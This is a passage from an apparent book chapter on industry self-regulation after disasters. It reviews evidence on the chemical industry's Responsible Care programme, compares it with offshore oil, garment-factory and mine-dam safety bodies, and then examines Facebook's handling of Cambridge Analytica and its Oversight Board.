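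Large companies such as Dow Canada wanted more, because most of the public judged them by the whole industry's behaviour. Then the Bhopal disaster happened, and a poll showed wide public distrust of the industry. In 1984 the association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership.

Experts from member companies then drafted six codes of practice with 152 elements, covering a chemical's life from research to waste disposal. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed each draft six or seven times on average. The association hoped voluntary action would forestall restrictive regulation.

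The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version of Responsible Care in 1988. Its members ratified it in October 1989 as a condition of membership. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the association's stated reasons included avoiding costly government intervention. It also argued that self-regulation could reduce pollution more cheaply than government rules. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of the code.

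### What members promised

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship, which means taking responsibility for a chemical after it leaves the plant.

The codes specified what companies had to manage but set no level of performance. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste and emissions but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

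Each year a company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. Members could "move at the pace that's right for them", as one of the association's publications put it, provided they reported continued progress.

### What happened to companies that fell behind

The American association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox published their research in 2000. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a legal reason for caution, since antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other.

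Peer pressure increased slowly. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the code at first had no deadline, and that only a consultant who compiled the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board told members to put every practice in place by the end of 1999. It also began giving the names of lagging companies to one of its committees, and board and staff members urged those companies to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the list among them, much as INPO shows utility executives each other's ratings.

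From the mid-1990s, members could also ask for a verification visit by a team of industry managers and outsiders. The team checked that a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not evaluate whether the plan worked. About half the members had received a visit by July 2000.

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested compliance by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about their policies, which the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question.

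Chemical distributors adopted a similar code in 1991 and enforced it more strictly. Their association required outside verification. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part, and later nine more for refusing an on-site audit. Distributors had more to lose, because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' practices, and a manufacturer could stop dealing with a careless one. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

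Nash summarises a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized Responsible Care members, all of which had started auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. But some said the code had little impact on their own activities, while others described a "whole new way of thinking".

The Canadian association asked one company to leave for failing to carry out the required public outreach. But when a trade association expels a company, the remaining members lose their influence over it, and its next accident will still damage the whole industry's reputation.

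### A free-riding example

Suppose an industry has 50 firms. A safety programme costs a firm 10 and saves the industry 50, for example by preventing accidents that would damage every firm's reputation. The saving is spread evenly, so each firm, including the one that paid, gets 1. The table shows what one firm gains or loses, depending on what the other 49 do.

| The other 49 firms | This firm runs the programme | This firm does not |
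|---|---|---|
| None run it | Loses 9 | 0 |
| All run it | Gains 40 | Gains 49 |

If every firm runs the programme, each receives 50 and pays 10, for a net gain of 40. But whatever the others do, a firm is 9 better off not running it. If all 50 firms reason this way, no firm runs the programme or gains anything.

If the association is certain to catch any firm that shirks, a penalty above 9 makes compliance the better choice. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 18. When firms assess themselves, the chance of getting caught may be close to zero, in which case even a heavy penalty does little. Strict inspection also does little if a firm loses nothing by failing it.

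Some firms may comply even without a penalty. A very large company that received more than a fifth of the saving would get back more than the 10 it spent. A group of 11 firms could also gain by acting together, because each would pay 10 and receive 11. The group might last if each firm believed that its own departure would end the programme.

A firm can also sign up and change nothing, which gives it the good publicity along with the shared benefit.

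### Whether members polluted less

To find out whether members ran cleaner plants, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared them with the other chemical companies.

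King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because counting only pounds would have treated arsenic like rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action. This threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so a pound of the most dangerous counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit that year, given its size and type of product, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

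Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, specialised in chemicals or had well-known names. These companies had the most to gain from a better industry reputation. Members also tended to pollute more than other companies in the same line of business, as one would expect if some were using the code as cover. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join after 1990 or that cleaner ones left.

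After 1990, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of their type. Non-members reduced their emissions faster than they had before 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. Members' pollution did not necessarily rise, and the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade.

The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the code slowed its members down, but are more confident that it did not speed them up. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

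Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the code had few costs and no means of enforcement (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). He said he was "skeptical of the prospects of industry self-regulation" but thought there were ways to solve the problems.

### Allowing for who chose to join

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so simply comparing members with non-members can mislead. If the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution were the ones that joined, their slow progress may have had nothing to do with the code. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the code's effect from the effect of which companies joined, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

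The researchers used instrumental variables, factors that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In a hypothetical example from one of their working papers, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code now costs Dow less because it already has to do part of the work, and if it joins, all its plants become members. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly make Dow cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana. Researchers can therefore use conditions at Dow's other plants to predict whether it will join, and then compare that prediction with pollution at the Louisiana plant.

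This doesn't work for a company with only one plant. For their full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed and how many plants in the same branch of the industry were members.

According to one study, plants owned by Responsible Care members emitted 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. That is a large difference, since pollution at all the plants was falling by only about 4 per cent a year. One possible reason is that companies treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution.

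The method has weaknesses. Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana too, although that would make the code look better than it was. More seriously, companies that were in the association before the code may have differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate ranged from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, which includes the possibility of no effect. Both versions provide evidence that the code did not substantially reduce pollution, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

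### Why accidents may have fallen anyway

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that the code prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69 per cent. By their rough calculation, this saved between $180 million and $800 million a year.

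In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.6 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.1 for non-members' plants. The code looks effective only after adjusting for how dangerous the members' plants were to begin with. The economists again needed a factor that predicted joining, and chose the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which the law already required companies to control. A company with a high share had less extra work under the code's pollution rules, but the equipment that captures these pollutants does little to prevent explosions or falls.

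The result depends heavily on this adjustment. According to the model, members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the code, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. Some difference is plausible, because members ran larger and more polluting plants. The estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require, and the economists found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

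Both findings could still be true, because a company gains more from preventing its own accidents than from cutting its emissions. An explosion can destroy a plant and bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. In the free-riding example, the firm that pays 10 gets back only 1. If a safety measure prevented 12 in damage to its own plant, the firm would have no reason to leave the work to others.

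A company might neglect safety measures if its executives paid little attention to them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the code corrected this by making chief executives sign annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings, and by requiring plants to audit their own safety. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment as well as attention. The law did not limit some of the chemicals in the Toxic Release Inventory, so a company could spend a lot on reducing them and get little back.

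This explanation is reasonable, but later data do not clearly support the accident result. Li and colleagues ran a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. But their data included only 150 accidents, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Certification by outsiders

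By 2002 some member companies were trying to distinguish themselves from the code, and government regulation had caught up with its requirements. That June the American association approved compulsory certification of each company by an independent auditor. Companies had to start in 2005 and finish the first round by the end of 2007, and they must renew their certificates every three years. The Canadian association had introduced outside verification in 1994.

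American member companies can choose between two certificates. One covers the association's own management system, and the other combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Both cover how a company manages its risks but set no limits on plant emissions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had warned against copying the pre-2002 code, which lacked outside certification. Their warning suggested that certification might improve members' results. Two studies tested this by comparing how members' and non-members' plants changed after 2005. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or a new federal rule.

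Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that it had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period. An earlier draft of the emissions study had pointed to a reduction, which led Li and colleagues to argue in 2014 that certification helps where a code is otherwise failing, but the published study does not support that argument.

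Certification may have had small effects that these studies could not detect, but there are reasons to expect little from it. An auditor who checks management systems is more likely to notice a missing procedure than slow progress on pollution. The 2014 paper also reports that the association had still never expelled a member for failing to comply, so a company that did badly had little to fear.

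Membership did bring one benefit. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that federal workplace safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members than to non-members, and may have been more lenient during them. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, counting visits made for other reasons such as accidents and complaints. Planned inspections matter because they can find a hazard before anyone is hurt. Making fewer planned visits to members would make sense if their plants were reliably safer, but the accident studies give only weak evidence that they are.

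### The code in 2026

Responsible Care is still a central programme of the American Chemistry Council. Charlotte Bertrand, one of its policy directors, told Congress that the council represents more than 150 companies. Nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo third-party audits, according to the council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

The American Chemistry Council defends the code mainly with its members' own results. In July 2026 it announced a third consecutive year of record employee safety, measured by the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses. Its president, Chris Jahn, said in *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) that Responsible Care "drives the safer operations that are fundamental to enabling growth". The council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) also reports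 a 24 per cent reduction in Tier 1 process safety events, the most serious class of leaks, fires and explosions. It rates 88 per cent of these events as low in severity, meaning a score of 3 or less on a scale that goes up to 135.

Process safety figures are more relevant to a disaster like Bhopal than the injury rate, which includes ordinary workplace accidents such as falls. A plant can have few falls and still store a dangerous chemical badly. But a decline in these figures among members could have causes other than Responsible Care, including new technology, government rules and changes in what the plants make.

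The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) makes the council's strongest claim. It states that companies in the programme are four times safer than American manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical business as a whole. These large differences are consistent with the code helping, but they could also arise because large companies with well-funded safety departments are more likely to join. The economists' more elaborate methods were meant to solve this problem.

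The council reports that since 2017 its members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent and sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39 per cent. Intensity is emissions relative to output, so it can fall when output grows even if total emissions do not.

Independent researchers could test these claims by comparing members with similar non-members, as they did for earlier years, but they would need to know which companies belonged and when. Li and colleagues report that the council refused to give them its membership records for 2002 to 2004, despite repeated phone calls and emails.

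## Other industry bodies: offshore oil, garment factories and mine dams

In January 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute modelled on INPO. The Rana Plaza and Brumadinho disasters also led to new bodies and standards. They differ in who runs them, who inspects firms and what a firm loses by performing badly. Comparing them gives some idea of which features matter.

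### Why the commission wanted an independent oil institute

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, was an obvious candidate to run the new institute. It had been writing technical standards since 1924, and the government had turned many of them into regulations. But API is also the industry's principal lobbyist. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, an industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily meet. The regulator relied on API's work, which weakened its own rules. At the time of the blowout, it had no meaningful rules on cementing a well or testing the cement.

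API had also spent years resisting a rule requiring every operator to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes how, when the regulator first proposed the rule in 1991, API asked it to wait for a voluntary standard, which API published in 1993. When the regulator tried again between 2006 and 2009, API replied that the industry had an admirable safety record and that the systems should remain voluntary. The government made them compulsory in October 2010, six months after the explosion, and based the rule on API's standard.

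The commission had some evidence that American practice was worse than it needed to be. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wanted the institute to audit its members and use rewards and sanctions. Companies would report their audit scores to their boards and insurers, and outsiders would evaluate the institute after five years. If the institute had improved safety, the regulator could make membership a condition of drilling. The government could require this because it controls access to the oil under federal waters. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* reports that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, saw any such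 body as an addition to strong federal regulation.

The commission recognised that INPO would be hard to copy. Reactors stay in one place and use a few designs, while oil companies drill in varied conditions with different equipment. Michael Bromwich, who led the offshore regulator, warned that inspections might expose confidential technology to competitors. Unlike the nuclear utilities, which shared liability, each oil company was responsible for its own spills, and the law generally capped its liability for damages, excluding clean-up costs, at $75 million.

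### What the oil industry built

In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create center for offshore safety* reports that API said its standards and certification arm, which is funded separately, would run the programme. The Center is still under API's control, since API approves its board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews the work it produces for members and the public.

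In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* repeated the call for a body with no advocacy role and suggested making the Center independent of API. The Center's director responded by describing its new audit tools and growing collection of safety data, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, and the Center stayed within API.

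The Center mainly accredits the firms that audit oil companies' safety management systems, whereas INPO sends its own teams into power plants. Since June 2015 the regulator has required every offshore operator to use an auditor accredited by the Center. API, which had opposed compulsory systems, wrote the standard behind them and controls the body that approves the auditors. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that API came out of the disaster with more influence. They also point out that the regulations do not require auditors to be independent of the operators they audit.

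The audits became more consistent under the Center, which made it easier for the regulator to compare them. But auditors kept finding similar problems. Five areas, including hazard analysis and the condition of equipment, accounted for more than 60 per cent of the deficiencies in the third round, which covered 52 management systems. All five had also been among the worst areas in the previous round. Half of the deficiencies in the third round involved putting policies and procedures into practice.

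The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), can halt an operator's work, but its published enforcement has mostly concerned late or missing documents. In 2013, for example, it ordered five operators to stop work because they had not submitted audit plans and audits. BSEE's *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024), which covers audits from late 2020 to late 2023, still recommended changes to the regulation to close gaps in performance.

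Many companies have stayed out of the Center. In March 2021 it had 18 members, while about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors worked in federal waters. The members tend to be large, and World Oil (2022) put their share of the industry's working hours at about 75 per cent. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, compared the Center's safety reports with government data and found that the reports included only three of the 12 occupational deaths between 2020 and 2024. At least six of the other nine involved companies outside the Center, and another occurred during work for a member.

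The most favourable assessment is the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). Its committee judged that the industry had improved considerably since 2010 and was approaching the middle of a five-level scale for managing the risk of catastrophe. The committee relied on its members' judgement because the data were too limited to show a trend. It credited several changes, including compulsory management systems, stricter rules for well control and better training, so its assessment doesn't show how much the Center contributed. It still saw no visible, industry-wide commitment to a safety culture, the lack of which was the commission's main reason for proposing an institute.

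After the spill, the government split its offshore agency so that one bureau could concentrate on safety. It has since merged that bureau with the one that leases the seabed, according to the *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) from the combined agency, MMA.

### Two schemes for Bangladesh's factories

After Rana Plaza, Western clothing companies disagreed about how much power to give trade unions. In May 2013, 43 brands joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. A smaller group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety that summer. Both schemes sent engineers into factories, listed the repairs needed and told members to stop buying from factories that refused to make the repairs.

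The main difference was who could enforce the brands' promises. Under the Accord, the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They brought cases against two brands in 2016, and in January 2018 one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers. The Alliance's members also had a binding agreement, but only with each other, so if they all overlooked a broken promise, no union had a contractual right to object.

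The two schemes were more alike on disclosure and repairs. Both published inspection findings for individual factories, which INPO does not do for reactors. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of the required repairs. The Accord's figure at about that time was roughly 90 per cent.

IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* argues that binding, independently run agreements deliver results where voluntary codes do not. IndustriALL is a party to the Accord, and the repair rates neither clearly support its argument nor refute it. Many factories supplied members of both schemes, so the Alliance may have benefited from the Accord's pressure. A completion rate also counts a new fire door and a strengthened column as one repair each, and the unfinished repairs may be the most expensive ones.

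The Accord has lasted longer. The RMG Sustainability Council, whose board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions, has run the Accord's inspections in Bangladesh since June 2020. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reports that unions and campaigners feared the council would not hold individual brands to the same binding obligations. Unions and brands then negotiated a new binding agreement, the International Accord, which now works alongside the council, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

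By autumn 2026, 300 brands had signed the agreement, the most for any version. The International Accord says these brands buy from more than 2,000 factories, which employ over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Pakistani programme had inspected 351 factories by March. Brands and unions renewed it from 1 January 2026, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026).

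IndustriALL reports more than 48,000 inspections since 2013 and a repair rate of 81 per cent. The rate was higher in 2018, but it can fall when new factories join or inspectors start checking for other hazards, so the drop does not necessarily mean that buildings have become less safe. The scheme has also resolved 1,831 complaints from workers. A complaints system addresses a failure at Rana Plaza, where workers had warned about cracks in the walls the day before the collapse and were told that the building was safe.

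The current agreement took effect in November 2023 for three years. IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023) states that the agreement then renews automatically, without negotiation. In spring 2026, IndustriALL wrote that renegotiations were coming and that unions wanted wider coverage and a stronger complaints system. Either side can still seek new terms, and automatic renewal keeps the existing ones in place if the talks fail.

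### The standard for mine-waste dams

Mines store tailings, the wet ground rock left after they extract the metal, behind dams like the one that collapsed at Brumadinho. In August 2020 the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents large mining companies, published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management together with the UN Environment Programme and Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investors' group. Mining Weekly's *ICMM members to reveal progress on implementing tailings standard in August* reports that the standard has 77 requirements and that ICMM's members make up about a third of the global industry.

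According to Dodgson's *ICMM publishes report on members’ collective progress towards full conformance with GISTM*, ICMM members accepted a deadline of August 2023 for meeting the standard at dams whose failure would have "extreme" or "very high" consequences, and August 2025 for all other dams. These categories are based on how much harm a collapse would do, not how likely it is, so a sound dam above a town can have an earlier deadline than a weak one in a desert.

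ESG Investor's *Mining on journey to holistic approach to tailings management* shows that the members did not fully meet the first deadline. They also missed the second. Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of members' 836 facilities fully conformed in 2025 and the other 33 per cent, or about 276, only partly. These figures combine sites due in 2023 and 2025, so they do not give a separate rate for the later group. Some companies did finish, including Freeport-McMoRan, a large copper producer, which reached full conformance at all its relevant sites, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*.

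Partial conformance could mean a missing document or a dam that needs major work, and a percentage doesn't show which. The totals also come from the companies' own disclosures. To provide an outside check, the standard's three founders have set up the Global Tailings Management Institute in South Africa, which UNEP says will oversee independent audits and certification. ICMM founded the institute with a UN agency and investors, whereas API alone controls the Center for Offshore Safety.

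Investors have tried to get companies outside ICMM to adopt the standard. The Church of England Pensions Board decided to publish the names of 126 smaller mining companies that had not confirmed they would do so. The companies that had committed to it made up about 52 per cent of the listed industry by market value. Such publicity can make it harder for a company to raise money, but it has less effect on state-owned mines or privately held firms.

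An earlier American case shows the danger of leaving waste dams to a voluntary plan. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, electric utilities opposed regulation of their coal ash and adopted an industry "Action Plan" instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

### Comparing the bodies

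The scores below are rough judgements. "Strong" means a feature puts real pressure on firms, "some" means it is limited or indirect, and "weak" means it is absent or has little effect.

| Body | Penalties | Outside inspection | Disclosure | Number of firms | Shared liability | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong: insurance costs and pressure from peers | Some: INPO staff and rival utilities | Weak: secret ratings | About 25 in 2012; every reactor owner | Strong: owners share the cost of a major accident | Strong: can close a plant |
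| Responsible Care (US) | Weak: no expulsions for non-compliance by 2014 | Some: auditors check management systems | Some: mostly group results | More than 150; many others outside | Weak | Some: separate safety and pollution laws |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Weak: relies on the regulator | Some: auditors it accredits | Weak: pooled, anonymous data | 18 in 2021; many others outside | Weak | Some: can halt work, but mostly penalises late documents |
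| Accord | Strong: arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Strong: engineers who answer to unions as well as brands | Strong: results by factory | 300 brands in 2026 | Weak: each brand answers for its own duties | Weak: relies on a contract |
| Alliance (2013–2018) | Some: lost orders for factories, but no union enforcement | Some: engineers working for a company-run scheme | Strong: results by factory | About 30 brands | Weak | Weak |
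| Mine-waste standard | Weak: pressure from investors | Some: independent certification planned | Some: companies report on themselves | ICMM members, about a third of the industry, plus others | Weak | Varies by country |

INPO is the only one of these bodies that includes every firm in its industry, and the only one with both strong shared liability and a strong regulator. Its industry also has the best safety record. Because these features occur together, this comparison can't show which of them matters most.

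Six bodies are too few to settle the question. Even if each of the six features were either present or absent, they could combine in 64 ways. The results are also hard to compare, since one body counts emergency shutdowns, another counts repairs and a third counts dams that meet a standard. All six bodies formed or grew after famous disasters, and the table leaves out industries that had a disaster but created no such body.

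A few cases can still cast doubt on whether a particular feature is necessary. The Alliance's factories reported finishing most of their repairs without a union contract, and American reactors improved while INPO kept its ratings secret. A union contract or public ratings might still have helped.

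## Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook blamed its 2018 scandal on an outside researcher and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that paid him. It later funded the Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that can overrule some of the company's decisions. Unlike INPO or the Accord, the Board covers only one company.

### How a quiz reached 87 million people

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife", which offered to predict a user's personality. Grewal (2018), in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, set out the company's version of what happened next:

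1. About 270,000 people downloaded the app and gave it access to information such as the city on their profile and the content they had liked.
2. The app also collected more limited information about their Facebook friends, if the friends' privacy settings allowed it.
3. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica and its parent, SCL, and to Christopher Wylie, who later exposed the affair.

Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, or about 320 for each download. Almost none of them had used the app.

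Facebook's rules at the time let developers collect friends' data in this way. Grewal, a Facebook lawyer, wrote that Kogan had gained access "in a legitimate way and through the proper channels". Kogan broke the rules by passing the data on. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Cambridge Analytica had paid him, through a company he controlled, to collect and transfer data for personality scores on about 30 million Americans.

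In 2014 Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, found that the company separately told developers of existing apps that they could continue for another year. Some developers kept their access until at least June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke.

### The case against Kogan

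Facebook published its account on 16 March 2018, just before newspapers reported Wylie's story. It said that Kogan had lied to the company. After learning in 2015 that he had passed on the data, it had removed his app and made everyone who held the data certify that they had destroyed it. It had since heard that some of the data survived, so it was suspending Kogan, Wylie, SCL and Cambridge Analytica. *Why Facebook Suspended the Accounts of the Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower* (Meyer, 2018) covered the decision to include Wylie, which looked like retaliation, although he had also received the data and certified its destruction.

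Facebook blamed a rogue actor, the app's developer, much as Exxon had blamed its captain. There was evidence for this account. In 2019 the FTC accused Kogan and Cambridge Analytica of deceiving the app's users by promising not to collect their names or other identifying details. Kogan settled, but he had earlier told reporters that Facebook was making him a scapegoat, that he had thought his app was normal, and that its terms openly allowed him to transfer the data.

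On 17 March Facebook added that it was "completely false" to call the episode a data breach. This was correct in a narrow sense, because nobody had hacked its systems or stolen passwords. But the company also claimed that everyone involved had consented, while the same post described an app that took information about people's friends, who had at most failed to change a setting.

Kogan's conduct explains how a political consultancy got the data, but not why a quiz could collect information about people who had never opened it. Even if he had obeyed every rule, he would still have held data on tens of millions of people without asking them.

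### What Facebook knew and had promised

Facebook had known about the transfer for more than two years. According to the SEC complaint quoted in NYU SEED, a database of the agency's enforcement cases, the company was aware by December 2015 that a researcher had improperly sold data on tens of millions of users. Facebook still told investors only that misuse might happen. When journalists began asking about Cambridge Analytica, it misleadingly said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2019). Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them, according to Engadget's *Facebook to pay separate $100 million SEC fine over Cambridge Analytica scandal* (2019).

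Facebook acted in 2015, but it relied on written assurances from people it believed had already deceived it. It did not notify the affected users until April 2018.

A 2012 settlement with the FTC also barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it shared personal information with others, and required a reasonable privacy programme. infoDOCKET's *FTC Imposes $5 Billion Penalty and New Privacy Restrictions on Facebook* (2019) reports that the FTC thought Facebook had broken the settlement order by sharing data about users' friends with app developers, even when those friends had chosen more restrictive settings. Four months after the order became final, Facebook also removed a notice about the practice from its main privacy page.

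The FTC described the failure as systemic. In a joint statement, the majority of its commissioners said that Facebook had let financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules against developers (FTC, 2019). If so, other developers who were valuable enough to Facebook could also have expected lenient treatment.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC (2019) called a record and which equalled about 9 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue. The settlement also created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it left the business model intact and did not hold executives responsible. The majority replied that a court would probably have ordered less. Because Facebook settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

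### The audit of other apps

On 21 March 2018 Zuckerberg promised to investigate every app that had access to large amounts of information before the 2014 change. By September 2019 Facebook had looked at millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands from about 400 developers. The total was about 69,000, according to court records from the Massachusetts attorney general's investigation. Facebook had flagged roughly 10,000 of these because they might have misused people's data.

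Facebook suspended most of the apps because their developers had not cooperated with its questions, and many were still in testing and had no real users. It said that a suspension did not necessarily mean an app had threatened anyone. But if only 1 per cent of the 10,000 flagged apps had misused data, there would have been 100 other cases. Facebook banned at least one app, myPersonality, for sharing data with researchers and companies without enough protection. The app had about 4 million users.

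The audit could not establish the true number because Facebook had no reliable way to see who had copied data once it left the company's servers. Facebook also resisted giving the Massachusetts attorney general details of the suspect apps, which made the audit's findings harder to check. The evidence still shows that Kogan was not the only developer who gave cause for concern.

### A private court for posts

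Privacy was one of several problems Facebook faced in 2018. Critics also blamed it for hate speech during the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and users complained that it removed legitimate posts under vague rules. That year Zuckerberg announced a plan for an independent body to hear content appeals. This body, the Oversight Board, is often called Facebook's supreme court. It chose its first cases in October 2020. Facebook renamed itself Meta a year later.

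Facebook chose the first few members of the Oversight Board, and they helped the company pick others, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). After that, the Board was to take the lead in selecting members. Its charter allows between 11 and 40 members (Oversight Board, 2023), and it had 21 in late 2025.

Meta pays for the Board through a trust, which handles the payroll, reviews the budget and formally appoints members, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). Meta cannot take back money it has already committed, but it can decline to add more when the existing funds run out. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content, according to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019).

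A user must first exhaust the company's own appeals and then has 15 days to apply to the Board, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*. Some cases are ineligible, including certain posts that are illegal. Meta can also refer cases itself. The Board decides which ones to hear, and its power depends on the type of ruling:

- **Decisions on posts.** Meta must restore or remove the post as the Board orders, unless doing so could break the law. Where practical, it must treat identical posts the same way.
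- **Recommendations.** The Board can suggest changes to Meta's rules or to how it enforces them. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but can refuse.
- **Policy opinions.** Meta can ask for advice on a general question, and this is not binding either.

The Oversight Board has no authority over which data developers can collect, so its remit does not cover the practices behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In its current bylaws, the Oversight Board (2025) describes its purpose as protecting freedom of expression by deciding on important pieces of content and advising on content policies. If it had existed in 2015, someone whose friend had taken Kogan's quiz could not have appealed to it, because there was no decision about a post to appeal. The remedy for the data problem was the FTC's settlement.

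### The Board's record

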